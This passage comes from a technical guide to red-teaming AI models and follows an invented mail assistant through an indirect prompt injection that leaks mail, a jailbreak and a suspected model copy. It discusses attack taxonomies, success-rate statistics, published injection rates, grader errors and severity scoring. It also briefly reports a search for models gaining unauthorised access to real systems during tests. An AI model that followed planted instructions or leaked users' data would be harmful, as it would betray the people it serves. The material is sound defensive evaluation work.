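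Wilson's own comments to ReversingLabs also complicate OWASP's explanation. He said attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, good defences can explain the low count only if they work mostly outside the model, for instance by limiting what a manipulated assistant is allowed to do.

A third possibility is that databases record prompt injections under other names. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) covers 295 GitHub security advisories that mentioned language models or related software. The advisories classify flaws in code and have no field to show whether a model was involved. When two of the researchers read 100 of them and applied OWASP's 2025 categories by hand, they found prompt injection in 18%, behind only supply chain risks (44%) and excessive agency (20%). The sample covers flaws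 in open-source packages, many of which may never have been exploited, so the 18% doesn't estimate how often attacks happen. It does show that prompt injection can be common in records whose standard labels don't mention it.

All three explanations predict a low incident count, so a larger count of the same kind wouldn't settle the matter. More useful evidence would include:

- **Blocked attempts.** If defences explain the low count, companies' logs should contain many injections that failed. If practitioners overrate the threat, attempts should be rare even against systems with weak defences.
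- **Similar products with different defences.** OWASP's explanation predicts many more successful injections, and greater losses, where defences are weak.
- **Causes of past incidents.** If databases mislabel injections, investigators who re-examine a random sample of data leaks should find planted instructions behind some of them.

Attackers beat every model at least once in CAISI's competition, which shows that injection is possible but gives little evidence of how often criminals try it. Until better evidence exists, a team has good reason to keep testing prompt injection heavily, because the attacks work and the low public count has several possible explanations other than low risk. The case for testing excessive agency is even clearer. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said in a statement published by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) that expert judgement and the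 incident record agree most closely on this risk.

### What 932 papers and six benchmarks cover

Research papers have biases of their own. Iyer and colleagues, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, measured some of these biases using 932 papers from 2023 to 2026, taken from a database run by Promptfoo, a maker of AI testing tools. They had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extract every named attack that works on a deployed model, excluding attacks on training. They then sorted the attacks into a scheme with 507 categories. The papers contained examples of 401 of these, and the researchers added the other 106 from the wider security literature and their own reasoning about threats.

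Gemini also did about 95% of the sorting. Human experts checked 200 of its decisions and agreed with 92%. In 13 papers that an expert read closely, Gemini extracted only 76 of the 85 attacks. The nine it missed were all lesser-known, and these matter most to a team looking for unfamiliar threats.

The researchers placed the 507 categories in a grid to find gaps. The rows give the attacker's target, and the columns give the defence the attack gets around. For example, "Instructions" covers attacks that override the priority of the developer's instructions, and "Disguise" covers attacks that hide a request from input filters. Each number below is the number of attack categories in that cell. Bold marks the cells that at least one of six public benchmarks tests.

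| Target | Instructions | Persuasion | Disguise | Images, audio or video | Planted content | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | **78** | **108** | **125** | **53** | 0 | 13 |
| Control of tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | **45** | 0 |
| Private data | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | **0** | 13 |
| Disruption of service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The benchmarks cover six of the 24 cells, or 25%. HarmBench, a collection of jailbreak tests, covers the four in the top row, two of them only partly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test agents with planted instructions, each cover the other two. The remaining benchmarks (AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT) also test for harmful output and add no new cells.

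None of the six benchmarks covers disruption of service, although published attacks have made reasoning models produce up to 46 times as many tokens as normal while still answering correctly. A benchmark that only checks answers for harmful content would miss such an attack, because detecting it requires measuring cost and delay. None of the six covers model extraction either. A team that built its library from these benchmarks would have plenty of material for F2, some for F1 and nothing for F3.

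The 25% figure depends heavily on the counting method. The bold cells contain about 80% of the 507 categories, because researchers have divided jailbreaks very finely. Iyer and colleagues prefer the lower figure because they think a large number of categories reflects research attention, not danger. That is reasonable, but giving every cell equal weight is also a choice. Some attacks on model internals require access to the weights, which an outsider attacking a hosted service doesn't have, so a company may be right to leave parts of that column untested.

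One zero in the grid is also misleading, because an empty cell doesn't mean that the attack doesn't exist. The cell covers stealing private data through planted content, which is what happens in F1, and InjecAgent alone has 544 test cases for it. The researchers call the cell a gap in their collection, but they may have filed such attacks under control of tools.

The collection also contains only English-language papers from one preprint site, and Promptfoo doesn't publish its criteria for including them. When the researchers checked it against an independent survey, they found only 8 of the survey's 26 relevant attack papers, although their scheme covered the techniques in the missing 18 through other papers. If the collection over-represents popular topics such as jailbreaks, other research will look rarer than it is. The researchers argue that neglected topics must then be even more neglected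 than their figures suggest, which seems backwards. This problem affects the benchmark results less, because the researchers read each benchmark's documentation to establish what it tests.

### Calculating coverage for a small library

A company can measure its own library with three counts. The first is the number of techniques in scope, meaning those that could apply to the product. The second is how many of these have a live test case, one that still runs against the current version. The third is how many the team has run this quarter. For the mail assistant, the counts might be:

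| Kind of attack | In scope | With a live test case | Run this quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 12 | 12 (100%) | 10 (83%) |
| Indirect prompt injection | 6 | 4 (67%) | 2 (33%) |
| Model extraction | 2 | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| Total | 20 | 16 (80%) | 12 (60%) |

The team can't test for model extraction at all, and this quarter it ran tests for only a third of the injection techniques, but a manager who sees only the 80% will probably think the library is in good shape. If each kind of attack counted equally, live coverage would be 56%, the average of 100%, 67% and 0%. The 80% is higher because jailbreaks have the most categories and the most tests, which also explains the gap between 80% and 25% in the benchmark study.

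The team could also raise live coverage from 80% to 89% without writing any tests, by declaring model extraction out of scope. The team should therefore report the percentage with a list of exclusions and the reason for each.

Coverage also doesn't measure how thoroughly each technique is tested, since a technique with one test case counts as much as one with thirty. Conventional security has the same problem. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* page describes a study of 144 rules for detecting attacks on Windows, in which linking the rules to ATT&CK techniques didn't show how thorough or how good the detection was.

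For attacks that succeed only sometimes, depth includes the number of attempts. At the 6% success rate assumed earlier for F2's jailbreak, a single attempt will fail 94% of the time, and fifty independent attempts will all fail about 5% of the time. The third column is therefore meaningful only if the team sets a minimum number of attempts before counting a technique as run.

Coverage measures whether a technique has been tested, not whether the system resists it. The technique behind F1 counts as fully covered because the team ran LIB-014's tests on 1 December, but the attack succeeded and the assistant is still leaking mail.

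Simple tools can show which parts of a library have been neglected. Atomic Red Team, a public collection of tests for ATT&CK techniques, now shows when its maintainers last updated each test and which techniques have no tests, according to Red Canary's *Atomic Newsletter* (2026).

### Why a fixed set of tests ages

Even a library with full coverage becomes less informative if its test cases never change. Developers can train a model to refuse the exact prompts in a public benchmark, or the prompts may enter its training data by accident when someone copies them onto a web page. The model then does better on the test but may not resist the same technique when an attacker changes the wording.

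Suppose the mail assistant's red team has 40 jailbreak test cases and 10 of them succeed. The developers train the model on all 40, and only one still works. The testers then write 40 new cases that use the same techniques with different wording, and 8 succeed. The success rate fell from 25% to 2.5% on the old cases but is 20% on the new ones, so most of the apparent improvement came from training on the test cases themselves. To detect this, a red team can hide some test cases from the developers, replace any that are later used to guide a fix, and report results for old and new cases separately.

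Changes to the product can also make a test useless without anyone noticing. If engineers stop the assistant from reading calendar invitations, the calendar test in LIB-014 will record a failed attack on every run until someone checks why. Each test should therefore confirm that the planted text reached the model. If it didn't, the result is "not tested" and the technique shouldn't count as run.

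New techniques also keep appearing. Iyer and colleagues counted 101 attacks that papers from the first half of 2024 presented as new. For the first half of 2026 they counted 357, even though they consulted the database in April. The number of papers grew just as fast, so each paper still contributed about 1.4 new attacks on average. Many of these are probably small variations, and the team doesn't need a test for every one, but it does need someone to read the new papers and decide which attacks to test.

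Programs can write some of the new cases. In Iyer and colleagues' scheme, 77 categories describe ways of generating attacks. Of these, 36 use automated generation, typically with one language model writing attacks on another, and 26 use mathematical optimisation. Only three involve people writing or guiding the attacks by hand. The imbalance shows what researchers publish, and an automated method is easier to describe and repeat in a paper than a skilled tester's intuition. It doesn't show that programs find more serious flaws than people do. A team can compare the two on its own product by giving each the same techniques and budget, then counting the distinct weaknesses each finds. Counting successful prompts instead would favour the program, which can produce hundreds of variations on a single weakness.

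## Recording a finding so that others can reproduce it

When an attack succeeds, the tester has to describe it well enough for an engineer who wasn't there to repeat it. A red team can borrow from the rules that companies publish for outsiders they pay to report flaws. Microsoft's bounty programme for its Copilot assistants, in terms last revised in November 2024, required a flaw to work on the latest, fully patched version of the product. The researcher had to give clear steps, in writing or on video. Microsoft also asked for the attack vector (the route the attack takes into the system) and the conversation ID, which identifies the exact exchange. For a critical flaw, the listed award was $30,000 with a high-quality report and $12,000 with a low-quality one.

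### What the record contains

An internal red team can record more than an outsider because it can see the system's configuration. The invented mail assistant's second finding, F2, is a jailbreak that produced prohibited content in 3 of 50 attempts. Its record might look like this:

| Field | Entry for F2 | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Library identifier | LIB-006, second test case | Two testers file the same attack as separate findings |
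| Model version | Tuned mail model, build of 24 November 2026 | Engineers try a newer build, see refusals and close the ticket |
| Application version | 3.8, production | Nobody can tell which release changed the result |
| System configuration | Standing instructions version 12; input and output filters on | A filter that failed looks the same as a filter that was off |
| Tools and permissions | Mail search and sending enabled, in a test mailbox | Engineers repeat the test on an assistant with different powers |
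| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, set explicitly; a new conversation for each attempt | The success rate changes and nobody knows why |
| Attempts and successes | 50 and 3 | A single refusal looks like a fix |
| Success rule | The reply gives the prohibited content in usable detail | Two people reach different verdicts on one reply |
| Grader | One tester read all 50 replies; a second read the 3 successes | A stricter grader looks like a safer product |
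| Logs | Full inputs and outputs, times, conversation IDs and the model that answered, in the restricted store | Nobody can recheck the verdicts |
| Observed effect | The user saw prohibited text; the assistant used no tools | Whoever ranks the finding has to guess at the harm |

The settings need to be explicit because a supplier can change its defaults. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the company's pre-release tests, the security firm Gray Swan had labelled some runs "without thinking", meaning that the model did not reason at length before answering. But the testers had left the option unset, and a change in Anthropic's default had turned reasoning on. In the corrected tests of agents that operate a graphical interface, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.18% of the time with reasoning and 3.57% without it.

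The log also needs to include the name of the model that answered, which may not be the one the tester requested. When Anthropic's filters for cyber or biology content block a request to Fable 5.1, an older model can answer instead. In one coding test, the older model, Claude Opus 4.8, gave 95% of the valid responses. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered. The filters determined which model answered each request, so those 369 may have been easier to resist. Even so, an engineer who knew only the product's name would probably try to fix the wrong model.

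### What three successes in fifty mean

F2's measured success rate is 3 ÷ 50, or 6%. The true rate, which the team would see if it repeated the test indefinitely under the same conditions, could be quite different. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. If the team repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

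The simplest textbook method gives F2 a range of −0.6% to 12.6%, and a negative success rate is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this problem and works better for small samples and low rates. With *p* as the measured rate, *n* as the number of attempts and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For F2, this comes to (0.098 ± 0.076) ÷ 1.077, or about 2% to 16%. If 30 of 500 attempts had succeeded, the measured rate would still be 6%, but the interval would shrink to between 4% and 8%.

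The number of successes means little without the number of attempts. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, has an entry on a test in which the automated scanner Garak ran one kind of prompt injection against OpenAI's model gpt-oss-20b. The model passed 253 of 256 checks, so the attack succeeded three times, the same number as in F2, but with 256 attempts the interval for the success rate is 0.4% to 3.4%. The entry also lists the model's developer, the company that hosted it, the exact test and the detector that judged the outputs, which gives anyone repeating the check a good start.

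The interval accounts only for chance, not for a faulty grader or a tester who tried 20 jailbreaks and wrote up the one that did best. The best of 20 was probably lucky as well as effective, so its measured rate will tend to be too high. The tester can correct for this by running the chosen jailbreak again and recording only the new attempts.

### What happens when the attacker tries again

Suppose an attacker tries F2's jailbreak ten times. If each attempt has a 6% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or 46%. If we replace 6% with the two ends of the interval, that chance ranges from 19% to 83%.

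Attempts are often not independent, though, because some versions of an attack work much better than others. Suppose the testers had used five wordings of the jailbreak, ten times each, and all three successes came from one wording. If we take those results at face value, that wording works 30% of the time and the others never work. An attacker who picks one wording at random and uses it ten times has a 19% chance of succeeding at least once, while an attacker who tries each wording twice has a 51% chance. The average rate is 6% in both cases, so the record should give results for each wording separately.

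Real tests have the same unevenness. In the coding test mentioned above, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and 9.26% succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the probability of all 200 failing in a given scenario would be about four in a billion, but they all failed in nine of the 40. An older model had a similar pattern, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, they would have succeeded about 38% of the time with ten attempts and 99% with 100.

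Attackers can also learn from refusals. The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) found that almost all confirmed jailbreaks of leading models came from attacks in which another model rewrote the prompt after each refusal. These usually succeeded within the first one or two rewrites, and further rewriting added little. Fixed templates, such as encodings and role-play, succeeded in at most 0.2% of roughly 50,000 attempts against each model.

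Attempts within one conversation affect each other too, because an earlier refusal stays in the model's input. A team that wants to know how often an attacker succeeds within ten attempts should therefore measure this directly, by running many separate series of ten attempts and counting the share with at least one success. The record should state whether the attacker could change the prompt between attempts and whether each attempt began a new conversation.

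### Reading the rates that developers publish

Developers' system cards contain the most detailed public figures of this kind. The figures below are for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor on 9 November. All the tests used indirect prompt injection, with the model's reasoning and Anthropic's general content filters turned on. The last column gives results with added safeguards against injection. In the coding and computer-use tests, these were classifiers that inspect a tool's output before the model acts on it. The browser test also used a classifier that can block the agent's actions.

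| Test | Attempts allowed | Success without injection safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark: 37 scenarios, 1,804 known attacks | 1, 10 or 15 | 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% | – |
| Coding, earlier automated attacker: 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | 9.26% of attempts; 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts; 18 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker: the same 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | 56.87% of attempts; 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts; 36 scenarios |
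| Computer use, automated attacker: 14 scenarios | 200 per scenario | 0.07% of attempts; 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts; 2 scenarios |
| Browser use: 110 scenarios | 10 per scenario | 2.64% of attempts; 10 scenarios | 0% |

Someone could truthfully quote either 0.07% or 57% for this one model. Even within a single test, the figure depends on what is counted. In the earlier coding test, the attacker succeeded in 9% of attempts but broke 78% of the scenarios at least once.

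The attacker's skill matters as much as the number of attempts. Gray Swan trained its automated attacker, Shade, on the same coding scenarios it later used for the test. Anthropic calls this set-up deliberately permissive, since real attackers usually don't know the target system in advance and risk detection each time they try. The browser attacks were less demanding in one respect, because testers developed them against an older model, Opus 4.7, and reused them.

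A stronger attacker can even reverse the ranking of two models. The earlier version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 and 9.26% against Fable 5.1 (both models reasoning, without injection safeguards), which made Opus 5 look safer. The stronger version succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 and 56.87% against Fable 5.1.

Benchmarks also change while keeping their names. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave Opus 5's success rate on the Gray Swan benchmark as 2.0% after 15 attempts. Anthropic's September card gives 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts. Between the two reports, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports and started including answers from fallback models, so the higher figure is not evidence that Opus 5 became easier to attack.

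Comparisons between companies are harder still. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates for indirect injection of 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% for three versions of GPT-5.6. For direct attacks written by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, the rate was about 0.05% on the version called Sol. Because the attacks, scenarios and safeguards all differ, a buyer can't soundly compare the 3.77% with Fable 5.1's 1.0% on the Gray Swan benchmark, which would make OpenAI's model look worse, or with the 9.26% from the coding test, which would make it look better. VentureBeat compared the documents for slightly older models and found that Anthropic used Gray Swan's tests and an internal browser test, while OpenAI used an internal test of connectors, which link a model to outside services.

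OpenAI describes its newer GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on offline tests and on internal and external attacks. This helps customers choose between those two models, but a relative improvement can't be compared with another company's success rate.

A comparison is fairer when one tester runs the same attacks on every model. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the best model from another developer was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others fell between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1's 1.0% is a large advantage, but there is some uncertainty because Gray Swan tested the Claude models with known filters and, as Anthropic understands it, tested the others through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards. A company choosing a model for its own product will learn more by running its own test cases on each candidate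 inside that product.

### When the grader is wrong

All these rates depend on a grader, human or automated, deciding whether each attempt succeeded. A *false success* is a failed attempt that the grader counts as a success, and a *missed success* is the reverse.

A program can do most of the grading for F1, the planted email that leaks another message. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends pairing each attack with its own detection method, such as a search for the sensitive data. It adds that when an attack triggers an action, checking for the action usually works better than scanning the model's reply. The testers could put a random code in the decoy message and search all outgoing mail and web requests for it. This would produce almost no false successes, but it would miss a leak if the assistant paraphrased the message and left out the code.

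F2 is harder to grade because somebody has to judge whether the reply is harmful. A model may agree to help and then write something useless, or it may invent a secret. Microsoft's bounty terms excluded cases in which the model only pretended to run code or supposedly revealed its standing instructions. It can also be unclear which model produced the output. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic examined a researcher's claimed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 and concluded that some of the outputs hadn't come from that model. Anthropic said the rest contained only general information that was already public. Because Anthropic was judging its own product, an outsider might reasonably want to check, and a log naming the model behind each output would at least settle where the outputs came from.

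Missed successes get less attention because nobody has a reason to look at them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The company first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. This search left out a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and these contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts with a simple filter and had Claude review the 9.2 million the filter flagged. The wider search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding known cases again is a useful check on a search, although four is a small number.

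A team can correct for both kinds of error by having people check some of the grader's verdicts. Suppose an automated grader reviews 1,000 attempts and marks 60 as successes, or 6%. People read all 60 and find that 45 are genuine. They also read 188 of the 940 supposed failures, chosen at random, and find 6 successes among them. That sample is a fifth of the supposed failures, so the grader probably missed about 30 successes in all. The corrected estimate is 45 + 30 = 75 successes, or 7.5%.

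If the team had checked only the 60 marked successes, it would have reported 4.5%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected rate. Checking supposed failures matters most when attacks rarely work, because there are then so many failures that even a small error rate among them means many missed successes. The correction is also uncertain. By the Wilson method, 6 in 188 is compatible with about 14 to 64 missed successes in total, which puts the overall rate between about 6% and 11%.

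Published measurements of a grader's accuracy don't carry over easily to another task. Iyer and colleagues measured how well Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted attacks from research papers, but deciding whether a reply contains usable prohibited content is a different task. The mail assistant's team therefore has to measure its own grader on the assistant's replies. F2 has only 50 attempts, so it is simpler for a person to read them all.

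### Recording a suspected copy

F3, one customer's suspected attempt to copy the model, has no success rate to record. Here, reproducing the finding means that a second analyst can get the same counts from the same logs, so the record has to state exactly which queries the first analyst counted. It might look like this:

| Field | Entry for F3 |
|---|---|
| Accounts | Three that share a payment card; a fourth with a similar pattern, link unconfirmed |
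| Volume | 410,000 queries from the three linked accounts, excluding failed requests; a typical customer sent about 6,000 in the same period |
| Time span | 9 to 27 November 2026, day and night |
| Pattern | Short, unrelated questions on many subjects, few of them about email |
| Access | Direct queries to the model; text replies only |
| Suspected copy | None located |
| Similarity | Not measured |
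| Other explanations | A large evaluation, resale to other users, or a faulty script |
| Evidence | Logs exempted from routine deletion; access limited to two analysts |

The accounts belong in one record because a customer can spread queries across several of them, and each may look unremarkable alone. But linking accounts wrongly would inflate the total and could implicate an innocent customer, so the count excludes the unconfirmed account.

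If the customer later launches its own assistant, the team could put 1,000 new questions to both companies' models and compare the answers. Shared mistakes are better evidence than shared correct answers, since any two competent models will often both be right. If the company's model gets 100 questions wrong, and the customer's model gives the same wrong answer to 40 of them while unrelated models do so for 5 to 8, the customer's model is probably related to the company's.

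The connection could still be innocent, since both companies may have started from the same open model or trained on the same public data. The comparison should include other models built on the same base, and the record should give their scores alongside the suspected model's. Dates also help, because if the customer's model made the same mistakes before 9 November, the queries in F3 can't be the cause.

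## Ranking findings by severity

Engineers use severity ratings to decide which finding to fix first. The mail assistant's three findings are hard to compare because F1 exposes a customer's mail, F2 produces text that the company meant to withhold, and F3 may let an attacker copy the company's model. Most public rating schemes suit only one of these harms.

### Microsoft's table for AI flaws

Microsoft publishes the table that its security staff use to rate reported flaws in AI products. Its bands are Critical, Important, Moderate and Low, so "Important" roughly matches "High" in other schemes. These rows matter most for the mail assistant:

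| Flaw | Condition | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection that takes another user's data or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf | The victim does nothing | Critical |
| | The victim must do something, such as click | Important |
| Model theft | The model's weights or architecture are Highly Confidential or Confidential | Critical |
| | They are General (internal but less sensitive) | Important |
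| | They are Public | Low |
| Extraction of another user's input to the model | The input is Highly Confidential or Confidential | Important |
| | The input is General or Public | Low |

F1 is Critical under this table because an outsider obtains a user's data without that user clicking anything. If the attack worked only after the user followed a link, it would be Important. The distinction makes sense because an attack that needs no click can work on every mailbox that receives the email. Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, so its staff use the table as a guide and may rate a flaw differently.

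The table also covers attacks that only influence what a model writes. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, the post that introduced the classification, treated a manipulated answer as out of scope if only the attacker saw it, and as more serious if other users saw it or if it affected decisions about them. By that reasoning, an email that made the assistant write a false summary would be in scope even if no data left the mailbox, because the summary would mislead the assistant's own user.

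For model theft, the rating depends on how the owner classifies the model. In its guidance for online services, Microsoft defines Highly Confidential data as data whose disclosure would do significant harm to the business. Disclosure of Confidential data, such as confidential source code, would do moderate harm. A company that sells access to a model it tuned itself would probably put the weights in one of these two classes, either of which makes theft Critical. But the model theft category applies only if the attacker can recover the model with sufficient accuracy. Nobody has shown this for F3, so it has no rating yet.

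Oddly, the table allows a Critical rating for stealing the company's model but at most Important for extracting a customer's private input, even though the guidance for online services lists customer data as Highly Confidential. A finding's severity can therefore depend on which row the tester chooses. If a planted email makes an assistant reveal what another user typed, one tester might call it prompt injection and rate it Critical, while another might call it input extraction and rate it Important. The library's rule for choosing a primary technique helps because it also determines which row applies.

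The band also affects what outside researchers earn. Microsoft's *Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program* ties rewards to this table and to the older one for online services, and offers up to $5,000 for a Moderate finding.

Microsoft doesn't assign a severity to harmful content. It lists 11 areas of concern, including weapons, hate speech and malicious uses, and classifies each reported issue only as in or out of scope. Its staff consider how detailed the answer is, whether the information is available elsewhere, and how the user interacted with the product. A team can use this classification to decide whether to investigate F2, but not to decide which of two in-scope jailbreaks to fix first.

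### CVSS, the usual score for software flaws

Conventional security teams mostly rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains. An assessor makes a fixed set of judgements about a flaw, and a calculator turns them into a base score from 0 to 10. Scores from 9.0 are Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 High, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, and 0.1 to 3.9 Low. In version 4.0, the judgements for F1 might look like this:

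| Metric | What the assessor judges | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker must get to the system | Network: an email is enough |
| Attack complexity | Whether the attacker must get around built-in defences | Low |
| Attack requirements | Whether the attack depends on special conditions in the target | None |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None |
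| User interaction | Whether someone other than the attacker must take part | None |
| Impact on the vulnerable system | Loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability | Confidentiality only |
| Impact on subsequent systems | The same three losses in connected systems | None |

The last two rows each contain three judgements, each rating a loss as None, Low or High. Assessors can disagree about F1's confidentiality loss. The test leaked one message, which suggests Low, but the same attack could probably reach anything in the mailbox, which suggests High.

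OWASP argues that conventional scores don't account for the risk an AI agent adds. In its example, an SQL injection flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0 is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but could be catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. OWASP therefore developed the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which starts with the CVSS score and adds to it according to what the agent can do. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026, according to Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026).

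### Working out an AIVSS score

The assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors. For the mail assistant, the scores might be:

| Factor | What earns a full point | Mail assistant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in production without human approval | Sends mail without asking | 1.0 |
| Tools | Broad, powerful tools | Can only search and send mail | 0.5 |
| Language | Ordinary language directly controls tools and plans | Requests and emails are ordinary text | 1.0 |
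| Context | Broad signals from its surroundings drive decisions | Any incoming email can affect it | 1.0 |
| Non-determinism | Behaviour varies widely, with weak safeguards | The same email gets different responses | 1.0 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | Logs show actions but not reasons | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Memory lasts across sessions | Remembers only the current session | 0.5 |
| Identity | Can take on different roles or cross between customers | Acts for one user at a time | 0.5 |
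| Multi-agent | Works with many other agents | Works alone | 0 |
| Self-modification | Can change its own tools or code | Cannot | 0 |

The factor sum is 6.0. The assessor then uses two formulas:

uplift = (10 − CVSS base) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

score = (CVSS base + uplift) × mitigation factor

The term (10 − CVSS base) is the difference between the maximum score and the base score. The factors determine how much of that difference the uplift adds to the base score.

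The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP puts the first two values close together because many attacks on agents are plain text that needs no programming, and attackers can use AI to turn a published description into a working attack. A red team's confirmed finding is a working demonstration, so the multiplier for F1 is 0.97.

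If F1's base score is 7.0, the uplift is 3.0 × 0.6 × 0.97 = 1.746, for a total of 8.746. The final score depends on the mitigation factor:

| Mitigation | What OWASP requires | Factor | F1's score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or weak | Nothing; this is the default | 1.00 | 8.7 | High |
| Partial | Some defences, but incomplete, unreliable or not properly validated | 0.83 | 7.3 | High |
| Strong | Effective, validated and consistently enforced defences | 0.67 | 5.9 | Medium |

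### Problems with the arithmetic

The choice of mitigation factor affects F1 more than all ten agent factors together. The agent factors add 1.7 points, while a claim of strong mitigation removes 2.9. Since no total can exceed 10, a finding cannot score above 6.7 with strong mitigation or above 8.3 with partial mitigation. If a product team persuades the assessor that its defences are strong, no finding covered by those defences can be rated High or Critical.

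OWASP guards against this by assuming no mitigation unless the assessor can demonstrate effective, validated defences. A red-team finding is evidence that the existing defences are ineffective, because the attack worked while they were switched on. In F1, the mail-sending tool should have required the user's confirmation, but the message still leaked. The team should score F1 at 8.7 until a retest shows that a new defence works.

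The limit can also overstate severity, because a 10.0 flaw would still score 6.7 even if a defence blocked it completely. OWASP set the limit because it considers agents too unpredictable for any tested defence to remove all the risk. It calls the 0.67 value provisional and says it will adjust it as organisations report how well their defences work.

The uplift pushes most scores towards the top of the scale. OWASP works through ten examples, all with a mitigation factor of 1.00:

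| OWASP's example | CVSS base | Factor sum | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Exploitation of an agent that directs others | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Unsafe control of critical systems | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
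| Supply chain | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| Missing or false logs | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

Three of the base scores are Critical, three are High, three are Medium and one is Low. After the uplift, seven are Critical and three are High. OWASP chose these examples to illustrate serious risks, so a typical set of findings might spread out more, but the formula also causes the bunching. In an agent with a factor sum of 7.5, a multiplier of 0.97 raises a flaw with a base score of only 0.1 to 7.3. Every unmitigated flaw with a working demonstration in such an agent is therefore High or Critical, so the bands do little to help engineers choose between flaws.

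In the last example, an attacker gradually shifts the goals of a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The assistant uses no tools, and OWASP rates the damage to confidentiality and integrity as low. Yet the score rises from 2.1 to 7.1, which puts it in the same band as F1. OWASP argues that the danger comes mainly from how the company has deployed the agent. When the uplift is much larger than the base score, it advises limiting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because patching the individual flaw will barely reduce the risk. That advice is useful for choosing a fix, and the ten factors help engineers see which limits to consider, but it is a weaker reason for treating inaccurate answers as urgently as stolen mail.

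The base score in that example also looks wrong. OWASP marks user interaction as active because the attacker must hold a conversation with the assistant, but this CVSS metric counts only interaction by people other than the attacker. Correcting this would raise the base score. If the scheme's designers can make this mistake, ordinary assessors probably will too.

An agent's connections can also count twice. OWASP tells assessors to include damage to every system the agent can reach when they calculate the CVSS base score. The uplift then adds more for tools and links to other agents.

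Within a single product, the uplift may not change the order of findings. If the ten factors describe the mail assistant, they have the same values for every flaw in it, so a flaw with a higher base score will also have a higher final score, provided that the threat and mitigation values match. The order can change between products, or if assessors score the factors separately for each attack, as OWASP does in its examples. But separate scoring leaves more to the assessor's judgement.

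OWASP warns against averaging AIVSS scores because they are *ordinal*, meaning that they rank findings by severity but don't reliably show how far apart they are. If one product has a finding at 9.8 and nine at 2.0, while another has ten at 3.0, their averages are 2.8 and 3.0, so the product with the Critical flaw looks safer. OWASP also advises treating scores within one band, such as 9.4 and 9.7, as equal.

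The same objection applies to the formula, which subtracts, adds and multiplies CVSS scores as if the distances between them were meaningful. A single disagreement about confidentiality can also move a finding into a different severity band. A second assessor who thought F1 exposed the whole mailbox might give it a base score of 8.7 instead of 7.0. The final score would then be 9.5, which would move F1 from High to Critical.

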